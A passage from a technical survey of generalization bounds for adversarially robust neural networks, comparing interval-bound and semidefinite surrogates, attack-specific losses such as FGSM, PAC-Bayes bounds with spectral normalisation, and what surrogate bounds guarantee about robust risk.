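$$l_k=\sum_{w_{kj}>0}w_{kj}\,\rho(l_j)+\sum_{w_{kj}<0}w_{kj}\,\rho(u_j),\qquad u_k=\sum_{w_{kj}>0}w_{kj}\,\rho(u_j)+\sum_{w_{kj}<0}w_{kj}\,\rho(l_j).$$

At the output, the lower value is $Tf(x,+1)$ and the upper value is $Tf(x,-1)$. The network with 125 million paths has 1,501 neurons, including the output, so the whole transform requires 3,002 numbers.

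This recursion is interval bound propagation, a method that computes lower and upper limits for each neuron from the limits of the previous layer. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives the same formula, with the weights split into positive and negative parts. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) traces the interval arithmetic back to Sunaga in 1958 and Moore in 1966. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the two methods agree from the first layer on, since an interval of radius $\varepsilon$ around every input coordinate gives a first-layer interval of radius $\varepsilon\|a_j\|_1$. For other norms, they agree if interval propagation starts from the first-layer limits above. Khim and Loh do not mention the connection, but it follows from the definitions.

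There is an even faster way to do the calculation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint $\mu$ and radius $r$. A layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias vector $\beta$ turns these into

$$\mu'=W\mu+\beta,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. To pass through an activation function, one applies the function to the two ends of the interval. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) puts the cost at about two ordinary evaluations of the network, compared with four when the positive and negative weights are handled separately.

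The first term of Corollary 2 therefore takes little compute to evaluate for networks of practical size. Gowal and colleagues, among others, train robust networks by minimising interval-based losses. Because of the equivalence, Lemma 2 also limits how much such a loss can rise from training to test data, at least for the networks without bias terms that Khim and Loh consider.

For multiclass problems, Gowal and colleagues use the multiclass tree transform, a vector of worst-case scores made from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on the others. They improve on it by merging the last layer with the comparison between classes. They subtract the correct class's output weights from the wrong class's and bound the difference in scores directly, rather than bounding each score separately.

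Suppose the two-neuron network has output weights $(4,4)$ for the correct class and $(3,3)$ for the wrong one. At $(1,0)$ with $\varepsilon=0.5$, each hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The lowest correct score is then 0 and the highest wrong score is 12, so the guaranteed margin is $-12$. Merging the layers gives the difference weights $(1,1)$ and a guaranteed margin of 0. Merging adds almost no computation, and it removes slack that appears only because the two classes' scores have a large part in common.

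### Where the intervals become too wide

Since the tree transform is interval propagation, results on the slack of interval bounds apply to it as well. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse linear networks, in which the layers are matrices with no activation functions in between. They show that the smallest box containing all the outputs has the radius

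$$\big|W_L\cdots W_1\big|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1,\qquad\text{while interval propagation gives}\qquad|W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1.$$

Both boxes have the same centre. The true range comes from multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values, so paths with opposite signs can cancel. Interval propagation takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation.

The two-neuron network is linear on the ball around $(1,0)$ because both neurons stay active. The two paths from $x_2$ cancel in $W_2W_1=(2,0)$ but not in $|W_2||W_1|=(2,2)$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the true output lies between 1 and 3, but the interval bound runs from 0 to 4.

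For two-layer networks, Mao and colleagues prove that the intervals are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. Nonnegative weights satisfy this condition, and so do some others, but the condition is very restrictive. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, one can freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 combined weights.

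The excess can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose every layer of a linear network has the matrix

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $H$ twice doubles the input, so ten layers multiply it by 32, and the true radius is $32\varepsilon$. The entries in each row of $|H|$ sum to 2, so interval propagation doubles the radius at every layer and reaches $1024\varepsilon$. Mao and colleagues find the same tendency in randomly initialised linear networks, where the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In a ReLU network, inactive neurons block both the real signal and the excess radius from interval propagation, so the result also depends on which neurons an input can activate.

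### Neither surrogate is always better

The tree transform uses the signal that a particular input produces in the network, but it allows different neurons to respond to different perturbations. The semidefinite surrogate partly enforces a common perturbation, but it subtracts the same penalty at every input. The following comparison uses $\varepsilon=0.5$ and output weights $v/2$ and $-v/2$ for the two classes, where $v$ contains the weights of the binary network.

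| Network and input | True worst score | Tree transform | Semidefinite surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Two neurons, $(-5,0)$ | 0 | 0 | −1.21 |
| $\max(0,x)$, $x=-5$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last row shows the effect of location most simply. The neuron receives a value between $-5.5$ and $-4.5$, so its output is zero throughout the ball and the tree transform is exact. The semidefinite penalty is still 0.5 because the gradient is 1 at other inputs, even though it is 0 everywhere near this one.

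In the last two rows both ramp losses equal 1, because even the true score is not positive. Khim and Loh give an example in which the losses differ too. It has three inputs, two ReLU neurons with weights $(1,2,3)$ and $(10,20,30)$, and three classes with output weights $(1,1)$, $(-a,-a)$ and $(-b,-b)$, where $0<a<b$. At the input $(c,c,c)$ with class 1 correct, the clean margin is $66c(1+a)$. For $\varepsilon<c$, the same perturbation, lowering all three inputs by $\varepsilon$, is worst for every neuron, so the tree transform gives the exact worst margin of $66(c-\varepsilon)(1+a)$.

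The semidefinite penalty is $132\,\varepsilon\max(1,a,b)$. With $a=0.5$, $b=10$, $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the tree transform guarantees a margin of 89.1 and the semidefinite surrogate gives $-33$, so with $\gamma=1$ their ramp losses are 0 and 1, respectively. The difference comes entirely from class 3. Its large weights determine the semidefinite penalty, even though it has the lowest score of the three classes and no permitted perturbation could make it the predicted class.

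For the opposite case, Khim and Loh take the same network with $a=0.5$ and $b=0.6$, but this part of their proof contains a mistake. They use the weights of class 3 to compute a semidefinite penalty of $79.2\varepsilon$, which is less than the $99\varepsilon$ that the tree transform subtracts. But the penalty is defined as the largest value over all classes, and class 1 gives $132\varepsilon$. The tree transform is therefore better in this example too, and no other choice of $a$ and $b$ makes the semidefinite penalty smaller than the amount the tree transform subtracts.

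The conclusion is still correct because the two-neuron network at $(1,0)$ provides the missing case. The semidefinite surrogate has a ramp loss of 0.21 there, while the tree transform has a loss of 1.

For a network with one hidden layer and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, both losses are upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so the smaller of the two at each example is also a valid surrogate. The Rademacher complexity of this combined loss is at most the sum of the two losses' complexities.

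## Losses defined by a particular attack

The semidefinite surrogate and the tree transform replace the maximum over perturbations with something larger. Other theorists remove the maximum by choosing an attack in advance and studying the loss at the input it returns. The simplest choice is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

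$$x_{\text{FGSM}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

FGSM leaves a coordinate unchanged if its gradient is zero. The FGSM loss is $\ell(f(x_{\text{FGSM}}),y)$, and computing it takes one gradient and one further evaluation of the network.

FGSM treats the loss as linear over the ball, so it finds the worst input for a linear classifier. It also finds a worst input for the two-neuron network at $(1,0)$ with $\varepsilon=0.5$, where it lowers $x_1$ to 0.5 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. The score there is 1, which is the true minimum and is higher than the lower bound that either surrogate guarantees.

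### A lower bound on the worst-case loss

Since an attack loss never exceeds the worst-case loss, the expected loss under the attack, $R_{\text{att}}(f)$, is at most $R_{\text{rob}}(f)$. A generalization bound for the attack loss therefore limits $R_{\text{att}}(f)$ but not $R_{\text{rob}}(f)$, which may be far above the bound.

A network with one input and one ReLU shows how far apart they can be. Let

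$$f(x)=1-4\max(0,\,x-0.25),$$

and take $x=0$ with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The score is constant to the left of 0.25, so the gradient at $x=0$ is zero, FGSM does not move, and the score stays at 1. But at $x=0.5$, which is also a permitted input, the score is 0. Under the ramp loss with $\gamma=1$, the FGSM loss is 0 and the worst-case loss is 1. If every example in the distribution were this one, the network would have no risk under FGSM and the highest possible robust risk, with no generalization gap in either.

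PGD fails in the same way if it starts at $x$. If it starts at a random point in the ball, it has a one in four chance of landing to the right of 0.25, and from there it climbs to the worst input. With five random starts, it finds that input about 76% of the time.

The zero gradient is not essential to the example. Adding a slight slope gives

$$f(x)=1+0.1x-4.1\max(0,\,x-0.25),$$

whose slope is 0.1 to the left of 0.25 and $-4$ to the right. FGSM now follows the gentle slope down to $x=-0.5$, where the score is 0.95, and misses the score of 0.025 at $x=0.5$.

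Xiao and colleagues group the FGSM loss with the semidefinite and tree surrogates because none of the three contains an explicit maximum. However, only the semidefinite and tree surrogates are upper bounds on the worst-case loss. A bound on the FGSM loss can contribute to a guarantee against every perturbation only if something else limits how far the worst-case loss exceeds the FGSM loss.

### Why one might want such a bound anyway

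Ordinary adversarial training computes an attack loss, and most published robustness figures, such as those for VGG-19, are error rates under an attack. The question of why robustness to PGD carried over so poorly to new images concerns $R_{\text{att}}$ and its training average, so a bound on the attack loss addresses it directly. Ordinary adversarial training already computes the first term of that bound, but not the quantity that the surrogate bounds start from.

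The training loss and the test error in a bound must be defined by the same attack. A bound for FGSM does not limit the error under PGD, and a bound for PGD applies only to a given number of steps and step size. Training with a weak attack is also risky because a network can lower its FGSM loss by becoming flat around each training example, regardless of its loss elsewhere in the ball.

### Where the gradient assumptions enter

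The perturbed input still depends on the weights after an attack is chosen, so the sample is not fixed, but the attack gives a formula for that dependence. The argument is easiest to follow for the fast gradient method (FGM), the Euclidean version of FGSM. FGM moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient $g_f=\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)$, so the perturbation is $\delta_f=\varepsilon\,g_f/\|g_f\|_2$.

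Both covering arguments and PAC-Bayes arguments need two networks with similar weights to have similar outputs. Under attack, the outputs of $f$ and $f'$ differ by at most

$$\big|f(x+\delta_f)-f'(x+\delta_f)\big|+\Lambda\,\|\delta_f-\delta_{f'}\|_2,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f'$. The first term compares the networks at the same input, so the usual theory handles it. The second depends on how much the attack moves when the weights change.

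Two assumptions control that movement. The first is a floor on the gradient, $\|g_f\|_2\ge\kappa>0$, which gives

$$\|\delta_f-\delta_{f'}\|_2\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\|g_f-g_{f'}\|_2 .$$

Without a lower bound on the gradient's magnitude, a tiny change could turn a gradient of 0.001 into one of $-0.001$ and send the attack to the opposite side of the ball. The second assumption, smoothness, requires the derivatives of the loss and of the activation function to be Lipschitz, so that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in $g_f$.

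These assumptions make the attack change gradually with the weights, but they do not guarantee that it finds the worst input. For example, the squared length of $(1+\delta_1,\,3\delta_2)$ is a smooth loss. Its gradient at $\delta=0$ is $(2,0)$, so with $\varepsilon=1$ FGM chooses $\delta=(1,0)$ and reaches a loss of 4, while the perturbation $(0,1)$ gives 10.

### Gao and Wang's bound for low-rank networks

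*Theoretical Investigation of Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao and Wang, 2021) bounds the Rademacher complexity of the FGSM loss for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The bound depends on the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices. Gao's doctoral dissertation, *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, contains the same work and explains the main idea that a deep network with limited norms and ranks can be written as a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables.

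Suppose one weight matrix has rank $r$. The layers above it then depend on the input only through $r$ numbers, so together they compute a Lipschitz function of $r$ variables. A finite list of functions can approximate all such functions to accuracy $\zeta$, and the length of the list does not depend on the number of layers. The bound therefore does not depend on depth, provided that the product of the spectral norms stays bounded. This is useful only when $r$ is small, because the logarithm of the list's length grows like $(1/\zeta)^r$ for general Lipschitz functions.

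According to *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025), the bound grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ times the product of the spectral norms without the low-rank condition. Gao and Wang also prove that the complexity under FGSM is always greater than without an attack. In their experiments on synthetic data, the complexity of low-rank networks does not depend on depth.

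The weak point is the gradient floor, which Xiao and colleagues describe as the requirement that $|\nabla\ell(f(x),y)|\ge\kappa$ for all $x$ in the domain. They object that this may not hold in practice, and that the final bound has $\kappa$ in its denominator, so it goes to infinity as $\kappa$ approaches zero.

For a sign attack, a floor on the length of the gradient is not enough for the argument above. The gradients $(1,0.001)$ and $(1,-0.001)$ are both long and almost identical, but FGSM moves the second coordinate in opposite directions. A floor on the magnitude of every coordinate prevents such flips, but it is a drastic restriction that few image classifiers are likely to satisfy. If each partial derivative is continuous and never zero on the ball, it cannot change sign there, so the loss is monotonic in each pixel. FGSM then finds the exact worst input, and a bound on the FGSM loss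 also bounds the robust risk.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for three attacks

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, used a different method, PAC-Bayes. It adds random noise to the trained weights and bounds the expected error by the training error plus a term that grows with the divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and a distribution chosen before seeing the data. If the noise rarely changes any score by more than a quarter of the margin $\gamma$, the bound carries over to the network without noise.

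They apply this to FGM, to the Euclidean version of PGD, and to an attack called WRM. For FGM, let $R_{\text{att}}(f)$ be the error rate under attack and let $R^{\gamma}_{\text{att},n}(f)$ be the share of attacked training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. For a network with $L$ weight matrices, $m$ neurons per layer and inputs of length at most $b$, they prove that, with high probability,

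$$R_{\text{att}}(f)\le R^{\gamma}_{\text{att},n}(f)+O\left(\frac{(b+\varepsilon)L\sqrt{m\log(Lm)}}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;P\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}PS\Big)\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}}\right),$$

plus a smaller term for the confidence level. Here $P$ is the product of all the spectral norms, and $S=\sum_{i=1}^L\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2$ adds up the products from the first layer to each later one.

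The attack's only effects are to replace $b$ with $b+\varepsilon$ and to introduce the factor $1+(\varepsilon/\kappa)PS$. In a network with four layers, each with spectral norm 1, $P=1$ and $S=4$. The factor is then 21 for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.1$, and 201 for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa=0.01$.

An attack with $r$ steps of size $\alpha$ adds a geometric series, because a change in one step affects the gradient at the next. The series stays bounded for any number of steps only if $2\alpha PS<\kappa$. Under the theorem's assumptions, no gradient is longer than $P$, so $\kappa\le P$ and the condition requires $S<1/(2\alpha)$.

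Farnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings violate this condition. They used 15 steps and a radius of about 2.44, so $\alpha$ is about 0.33 and $1/(2\alpha)$ is about 1.54. The two convolutional layers of their normalised AlexNet, a small image classifier, each had a spectral norm of 1.60, so the first layer alone makes $S$ too large. Together, the two layers make $S$ at least 4.16, and over 15 steps the formula then multiplies the ordinary complexity term by more than two million.

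Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's WRM subtracts a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|\delta\|_2^2$ from the loss instead of fixing a radius. If $\lambda$ is larger than the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the penalised problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The factor $\varepsilon/\kappa$ then becomes $1/(\lambda-PS)$, so a limit on curvature replaces the gradient floor. The attack is exact, but for an adversary penalised for distance rather than one free to move anywhere within $\varepsilon$.

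### Spectral normalisation and the measured gaps

All three bounds fall when the spectral norms fall, so Farnia and colleagues proposed limiting the norms during training. After each update, they replace a weight matrix $W$ with $W/\max(1,\|W\|_2/\beta)$, which reduces its spectral norm to $\beta$ if it is larger and otherwise leaves the matrix unchanged. They chose $\beta$ by testing four to six values on 500 held-out examples.

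For a convolutional layer, the relevant norm is the norm of the whole operation, since a small filter can amplify the same pixel many times. An earlier method normalised only the filter and, with a target norm of 1.6, left two layers with actual norms of 7.72 and 7.45.

The following accuracies are for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Each row uses the same attack in training and testing. PGM is the paper's name for the multi-step attack, and gaps are in percentage points.

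| Attack | Train / test | Gap | Train / test, normalised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 79% | 21 | 100% / 79% | 21 |
| FGM, $\ell_2$ | 98% / 54% | 44 | 93% / 63% | 30 |
| FGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 100% / 51% | 49 | 67% / 56% | 11 |
| PGM, $\ell_2$ | 99% / 50% | 49 | 92% / 62% | 30 |
| PGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 99% / 44% | 55 | 86% / 54% | 32 |
| WRM | 100% / 61% | 39 | 76% / 65% | 11 |

The gaps narrow under every attack, but part of the change comes from worse training accuracy. In the third row, the gap falls by 38 points because training accuracy drops by 33 and test accuracy rises by only 5. The test accuracies are better evidence that the method works. Normalisation raised test accuracy in 31 of the 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, and lowered it in none. It often made little difference on MNIST, where most of the gaps were already small.

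Other regularizers also raised the validation accuracy of AlexNet trained against PGM, from 48% with no regularization to 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization and 55% with weight decay, but spectral normalization raised it most, to 60%. These results support controlling spectral norms, but they do not show that the bounds predict the size of the generalization gap. Farnia and colleagues report that spectral normalization tightened the FGM and PGM bounds by a factor of about $10^5$, far more than any change in the measured gaps.

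### Unfolding networks

Kouni applied the same approach to compressed sensing, a regression problem where the task is to recover a signal $x$ from a small number of noisy measurements $z=Ax+e$, for example in medical imaging. Classical algorithms repeat a fixed update until the estimate converges. An unfolding network turns each repetition into a layer and learns part of the update from data. Kouni studies ADMM-DAD, an unfolding network that uses the same learned $N\times n$ matrix $W$ in every layer, where $n$ is the length of the signal and $N>n$.

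Kouni begins with the maximum squared error over all perturbations of the measurements with Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, then replaces this maximum with the error at the perturbation given by the FGM formula. Her "adversarial Rademacher complexity" therefore describes the loss under FGM rather than the maximum loss. The substitution can change the result even for a linear decoder, as in the earlier example where the loss was 4 instead of 10.

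The proof shows that the attacked network's output is Lipschitz in $W$, with a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers $L$ and linearly with $\varepsilon$. It then covers the set of possible matrices. The resulting bound depends on the constant only through its logarithm, so the exponential dependence on $L$ becomes linear. The floor $\kappa$ enters the constant as $1/\kappa^2$ and so is also inside the logarithm, which means a small $\kappa$ loosens this bound much less than it loosens Farnia and colleagues' bound.

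Kouni summarises the rate for $s$ training examples as $\sqrt{NL\log(1+\varepsilon)/s}$. This cannot be right at $\varepsilon=0$, where it would imply no generalization gap without an attack. The logarithm of a constant of order $C^L(1+\varepsilon)$ is $L\log C+\log(1+\varepsilon)$, so, up to constants, the rate should contain the sum of $L$ and $\log(1+\varepsilon)$ instead of their product. The attack then hardly affects the bound at the small radii of interest.

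In experiments with ten-layer networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and $N=10n$, the measured gap in mean squared error was $0.18\times10^{-4}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$, $0.41\times10^{-4}$ at 0.1 and $1.16\times10^{-4}$ at 1. The gap grew by a factor of 6.4 over this range, while $\sqrt{\log(1+\varepsilon)}$ grows by a factor of 8.3. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the gap grew by a factor of about 27 over the same range. The gap also increased with $\varepsilon$ under a ten-step PGD attack, which the theorem does not cover.

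All of these gaps are much smaller than the bound. The matrix $W$ has about 10.5 million entries and there are 50,000 training images, so the factor $\sqrt{Nn/s}$ in the theorem is 14.5 before any constants, while the error under the strongest FGM attack was 0.034. For ISTA-net, a baseline network, the gap on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.0070 to 0.0015 as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 1, but the test error under attack rose from 0.023 to 0.229.

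### Do the assumptions hold for ReLU networks?

The gradient floor fails wherever every neuron that could affect the output is inactive, as in the two-neuron network at $(-5,0)$. A class defined only by upper limits on the weights includes the network whose weights are all zero, so no positive $\kappa$ holds for the whole class.

The loss may be nearly flat even where the score is steep. The slope of the logistic loss at a score of $s$ is $1/(1+e^{s})$, which is about 0.000045 at $s=10$. If the score's gradient has length 1, $\kappa$ can be no larger than 0.000045, so with $\varepsilon=0.5$ the ratio $\varepsilon/\kappa$ is at least about 11,000. The ratio gets worse during training as the network becomes more confident on its training examples. The gradient of squared error is zero at a perfect reconstruction, so Kouni's floor excludes networks that reconstruct their data perfectly.

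Farnia and colleagues checked the assumed lower bound on gradient norms by plotting the norms for a normalised AlexNet at its training examples, and concluded that the bound seemed to hold. However, the theorem requires it to hold for every label, every input within $\varepsilon$ of the data's support, and every network in the class. *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) lists both Farnia and colleagues' paper and Gao and Wang's among those that rely on unrealistic assumptions.

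A ReLU network is not smooth unless it is linear, because the derivative of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. Farnia and colleagues say that their theorems cover smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent and the ELU, but not the ReLU. In their experiments, ReLU and ELU networks behaved alike. Under the $\ell_2$ PGM attack, normalisation raised the test accuracy of AlexNet from 50% to 62% with ReLUs and from 53% to 61% with ELUs. Kouni's network uses soft thresholding, whose derivative also jumps. She assigns the derivative a value at the jump, but it is still discontinuous there, and her Lipschitz argument requires the gradient to change gradually.

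The jump matters because it can move the attack across the ball. Replace 0.25 in the sloped example with a bias $c$:

$$f_c(x)=1+0.1x-4.1\max(0,\,x-c).$$

The slope is always 0.1 or $-4$, so the gradient floor holds for the score. At $x=0$ with $c=0.001$, FGSM moves the input down to $-0.5$, where the score is 0.95. With $c=-0.001$, it moves the input up to 0.5, where the score is about $-1$. The two networks differ by less than 0.01 at every input, but their scores under attack differ by almost 2.

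The true worst score is about $-1$ for both networks. In general, if two losses differ by at most some amount everywhere in the ball, their maxima differ by at most that amount. The worst-case loss therefore changes gradually as the network changes, without any assumption about gradients. Xiao and colleagues use this property in their bound for deep networks.

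## What a bound on the surrogate proves about robust risk

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked training examples. Users of the network need to know its robust risk, which covers new examples and every permitted perturbation. A surrogate bound helps connect the two, but theorists disagree about how much it proves. Some want to bound the robust risk itself, and others want to bound the gap between the robust risk and its average over the training set.

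### From attacked training examples to the robust risk

Let $R_{\text{att},n}(f)$ be the average loss on the $n$ training examples after a particular attack. The robust risk differs from this average by a sum of four quantities:

$$R_{\text{rob}}-R_{\text{att},n}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{rob}}-R_{\text{sur}})}_{\text{minus expected slack}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{sur}}-R_{\text{sur},n})}_{\text{surrogate gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{sur},n}-R_{\text{rob},n})}_{\text{training slack}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{rob},n}-R_{\text{att},n})}_{\text{attack shortfall}}.$$

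The expected slack is the average amount by which the surrogate exceeds the worst-case loss on new data. It is never negative, so subtracting it cannot raise the total.

The Rademacher bound controls only the surrogate gap. With high probability, this gap is at most $\hat c_n$ for every network in the class, where $\hat c_n$ is the sum of the bound's complexity and confidence terms. If the limits on the weights and inputs stay fixed, $\hat c_n$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$.

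The training slack is the average amount by which the surrogate exceeds the worst-case ramp loss on the training examples, and more data need not reduce it. Suppose every example is the point $(1,0)$ with label $+1$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the two-neuron network has a worst-case ramp loss of 0 and a tree-transform loss of 1, so its training slack is 1 however many examples there are. The attack shortfall is the loss that the attack failed to find, and reducing it requires a stronger attack rather than more data.

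For a network chosen before anyone sees the data, the training slack approaches the expected slack as $n$ grows, so the two cancel and the robust generalization gap vanishes. But training can produce a network whose worst-case loss is low on the training examples and high elsewhere, while its surrogate loss is high on both. Its training slack is larger than its expected slack. To limit the difference, we would need to bound the complexity of the slack, which contains the worst-case loss that theorists introduced surrogates to avoid.

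The surrogate bound drops only the expected slack. The training slack and the attack shortfall are hard to measure separately because both depend on $R_{\text{rob},n}$, but their sum, $R_{\text{sur},n}-R_{\text{att},n}$, is easy to compute. Adding this sum to the attacked training loss gives the surrogate training loss, so the bound becomes $R_{\text{rob}}\le R_{\text{sur},n}+\hat c_n$.

### Two networks with the same complexity term

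The numbers in this table are invented. The two networks belong to the same class, so they have the same $\hat c_n$, which we take to be 0.10. (For real networks it is usually much larger.)

| Invented values | Trained on the surrogate | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss under PGD | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Plus attack shortfall | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Plus training slack | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Surrogate training loss | 0.25 | 0.95 |
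| Plus surrogate gap | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Minus expected slack | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Robust risk | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Bound on the robust risk | 0.35 | 1.05 |

In practice, we would know only the loss under PGD, the surrogate training loss and the bound. From these we could conclude that the surrogate-trained network has a robust risk of at most 0.35. The PGD-trained network is actually more robust, but we couldn't tell, because its bound is at least 1 and robust risk can never exceed 1.

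With a hundred times as many examples, $\hat c_n$ would fall to about 0.01. If the surrogate training losses stayed the same, the bounds would be 0.26 and 0.96, and the second, for the PGD-trained network, would still be almost useless. Raghunathan and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted PGD but also had no useful certificate.

### The objection about the generalization gap

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, objected that surrogate bounds "might not lead to meaningful generalization bounds on the original adversarial loss". Yin et al. and Khim and Loh bound the complexity of the surrogate losses, but the robust generalization gap depends on the complexity of the worst-case losses, which such a bound does not limit.

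The constant surrogate confirms this premise, because its complexity is zero whatever networks the class contains. One of them could have a worst-case loss of 0 on every training example and 1 everywhere else, which would make its surrogate gap 0 and its robust gap 1. The surrogate bound on its robust risk would still be correct, because the bound would be 1 plus a confidence term. The objection therefore shows that a small surrogate complexity does not imply a small robust gap, but it does not invalidate the upper bound on the risk.

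Mustafa, Lei and Kloft repeat the objection in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* and add one specific to the tree transform. Moving the maximum through each layer multiplies the slack, so the surrogate can become useless for deep networks. We saw this in the ten-layer linear network, where the interval radius was 32 times the true radius.

Depth alone does not determine the slack. A binary ReLU network with only nonnegative weights has no slack at any depth. The worst perturbation for every neuron lowers all input coordinates by $\varepsilon$ if the label is $+1$ and raises them all by $\varepsilon$ if it is $-1$, so the separate perturbations in the tree are identical. Such networks are too restricted for most tasks, but training on the surrogate can also reduce slack without restricting the signs of the weights. The exponential growth is a good reason to expect high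 surrogate losses for deep networks trained in other ways, but it does not show that the bound is useless for every deep network.

Xiao and colleagues state the objection more strongly. In a table comparing the approaches, they write that surrogate bounds "cannot bound the robust generalization gap". They are more precise in an appendix, where they acknowledge that the tree transform gives an upper bound on the robust risk. They point out that the bound's training term differs from the loss that adversarial training minimises, and that the bound does not directly describe the difference between robust training and test performance.

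Taken literally, the statement in the table is too strong. Subtracting $R_{\text{rob},n}$ from both sides of the surrogate bound gives

$$R_{\text{rob}}-R_{\text{rob},n}\;\le\;(R_{\text{sur},n}-R_{\text{rob},n})+\hat c_n .$$

The robust gap is therefore at most the training slack plus $\hat c_n$. In the invented example, this bound is 0.17 for the surrogate-trained network, whose true gap is 0.04, and 0.97 for the PGD-trained network, whose true gap is 0.09.

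We can compute a limit on the gap without knowing $R_{\text{rob},n}$. The attacked training loss $R_{\text{att},n}$ is never larger than $R_{\text{rob},n}$, so substituting it for $R_{\text{rob},n}$ on the right-hand side gives the slightly looser limit $R_{\text{sur},n}-R_{\text{att},n}+\hat c_n$, which is 0.19 for the surrogate-trained network.

A surrogate bound alone cannot show that the gap vanishes as the training set grows, because the training slack need not vanish. In the example where every input is $(1,0)$, the right-hand side is at least 1 for every $n$, although the true gap is always 0. This limitation matters when explaining why robustness on training data fails to carry over to test data.

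For the FGSM loss, which is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, the objection holds in full.

### Direct bounds have a similar problem with measured gaps

The limitation about the training term also affects bounds on the worst-case loss itself. Experiments usually measure the gap under a particular attack, as with VGG-19. Let $\tilde c_n$ be the complexity and confidence terms for the worst-case losses. Since $R_{\text{att}}\le R_{\text{rob}}$, a direct bound gives

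$$R_{\text{att}}-R_{\text{att},n}\;\le\;(R_{\text{rob},n}-R_{\text{att},n})+\tilde c_n .$$

The attack shortfall now plays the role that the training slack played for the surrogate, and more data does not necessarily reduce it either. The shortfall is probably much smaller than the training slack for a network trained against a strong attack. Confirming this would require an upper bound on the empirical robust risk, which a certificate provides.

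### What the surrogate bound does guarantee

Khim and Loh describe their bounds as a "sample-based guarantee on the risk of a trained predictor", which is a different goal from limiting the gap. Their guarantee covers every network in the class, whether training minimised the surrogate, used PGD or involved no adversary. It also covers every attack within the permitted radius, including attacks not yet invented.

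For someone relying on a network, a bound on the risk is usually more useful than a bound on the gap, because a network that fails on both training and test data can also have a small gap. Xiao and colleagues observed this when they varied weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, in adversarial training. Moderate penalties narrowed the robust gap but raised the training error. At a weight decay of $9\times10^{-3}$, the network failed to learn and had 90% error in both training and testing, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

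The guarantee is informative only when both the surrogate training loss and $\hat c_n$ are small. A low surrogate loss usually requires training on the surrogate or on a related upper bound. The bound also holds for a network trained against PGD, but it is uninformative if that network's surrogate training loss is already close to 1.

The limits on the weights must also be fixed before anyone sees the data. Xiao and colleagues instead set each limit to the corresponding norm of the trained network, as is common when evaluating such bounds. To make this rigorous, one can apply the theorem to a fine grid of possible limits, divide the failure probability $\delta$ among them, and use the smallest limits that the trained network satisfies. This correction slightly increases the bound and works for both surrogate and direct bounds.

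A simpler way to obtain a guarantee for one finished network is to compute its average surrogate loss on examples not used in training or model selection. With 10,000 such examples and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that $R_{\text{sur}}$ exceeds this average by at most 0.015, with 99% confidence. The robust risk is at most $R_{\text{sur}}$, so it also exceeds the average by at most 0.015, and this bound has no complexity term.

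The Rademacher bound is therefore more useful for identifying properties, such as the norms of the weights, that help keep the surrogate loss on new data close to the training loss than for certifying a particular network. A held-out average can show whether the two losses are close, but not why.

### Bounds on the worst-case loss itself

Theorists have since bounded the complexity of the worst-case losses directly, first for networks with one hidden layer and then for deeper ones. In the following table, $m$ is the largest width of any layer and $d$ is the input dimension. The width column lists only explicit factors, and the norms may also grow with width.

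| Bound | Loss | Hidden layers | Limits on the weights | Width factor | Training term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
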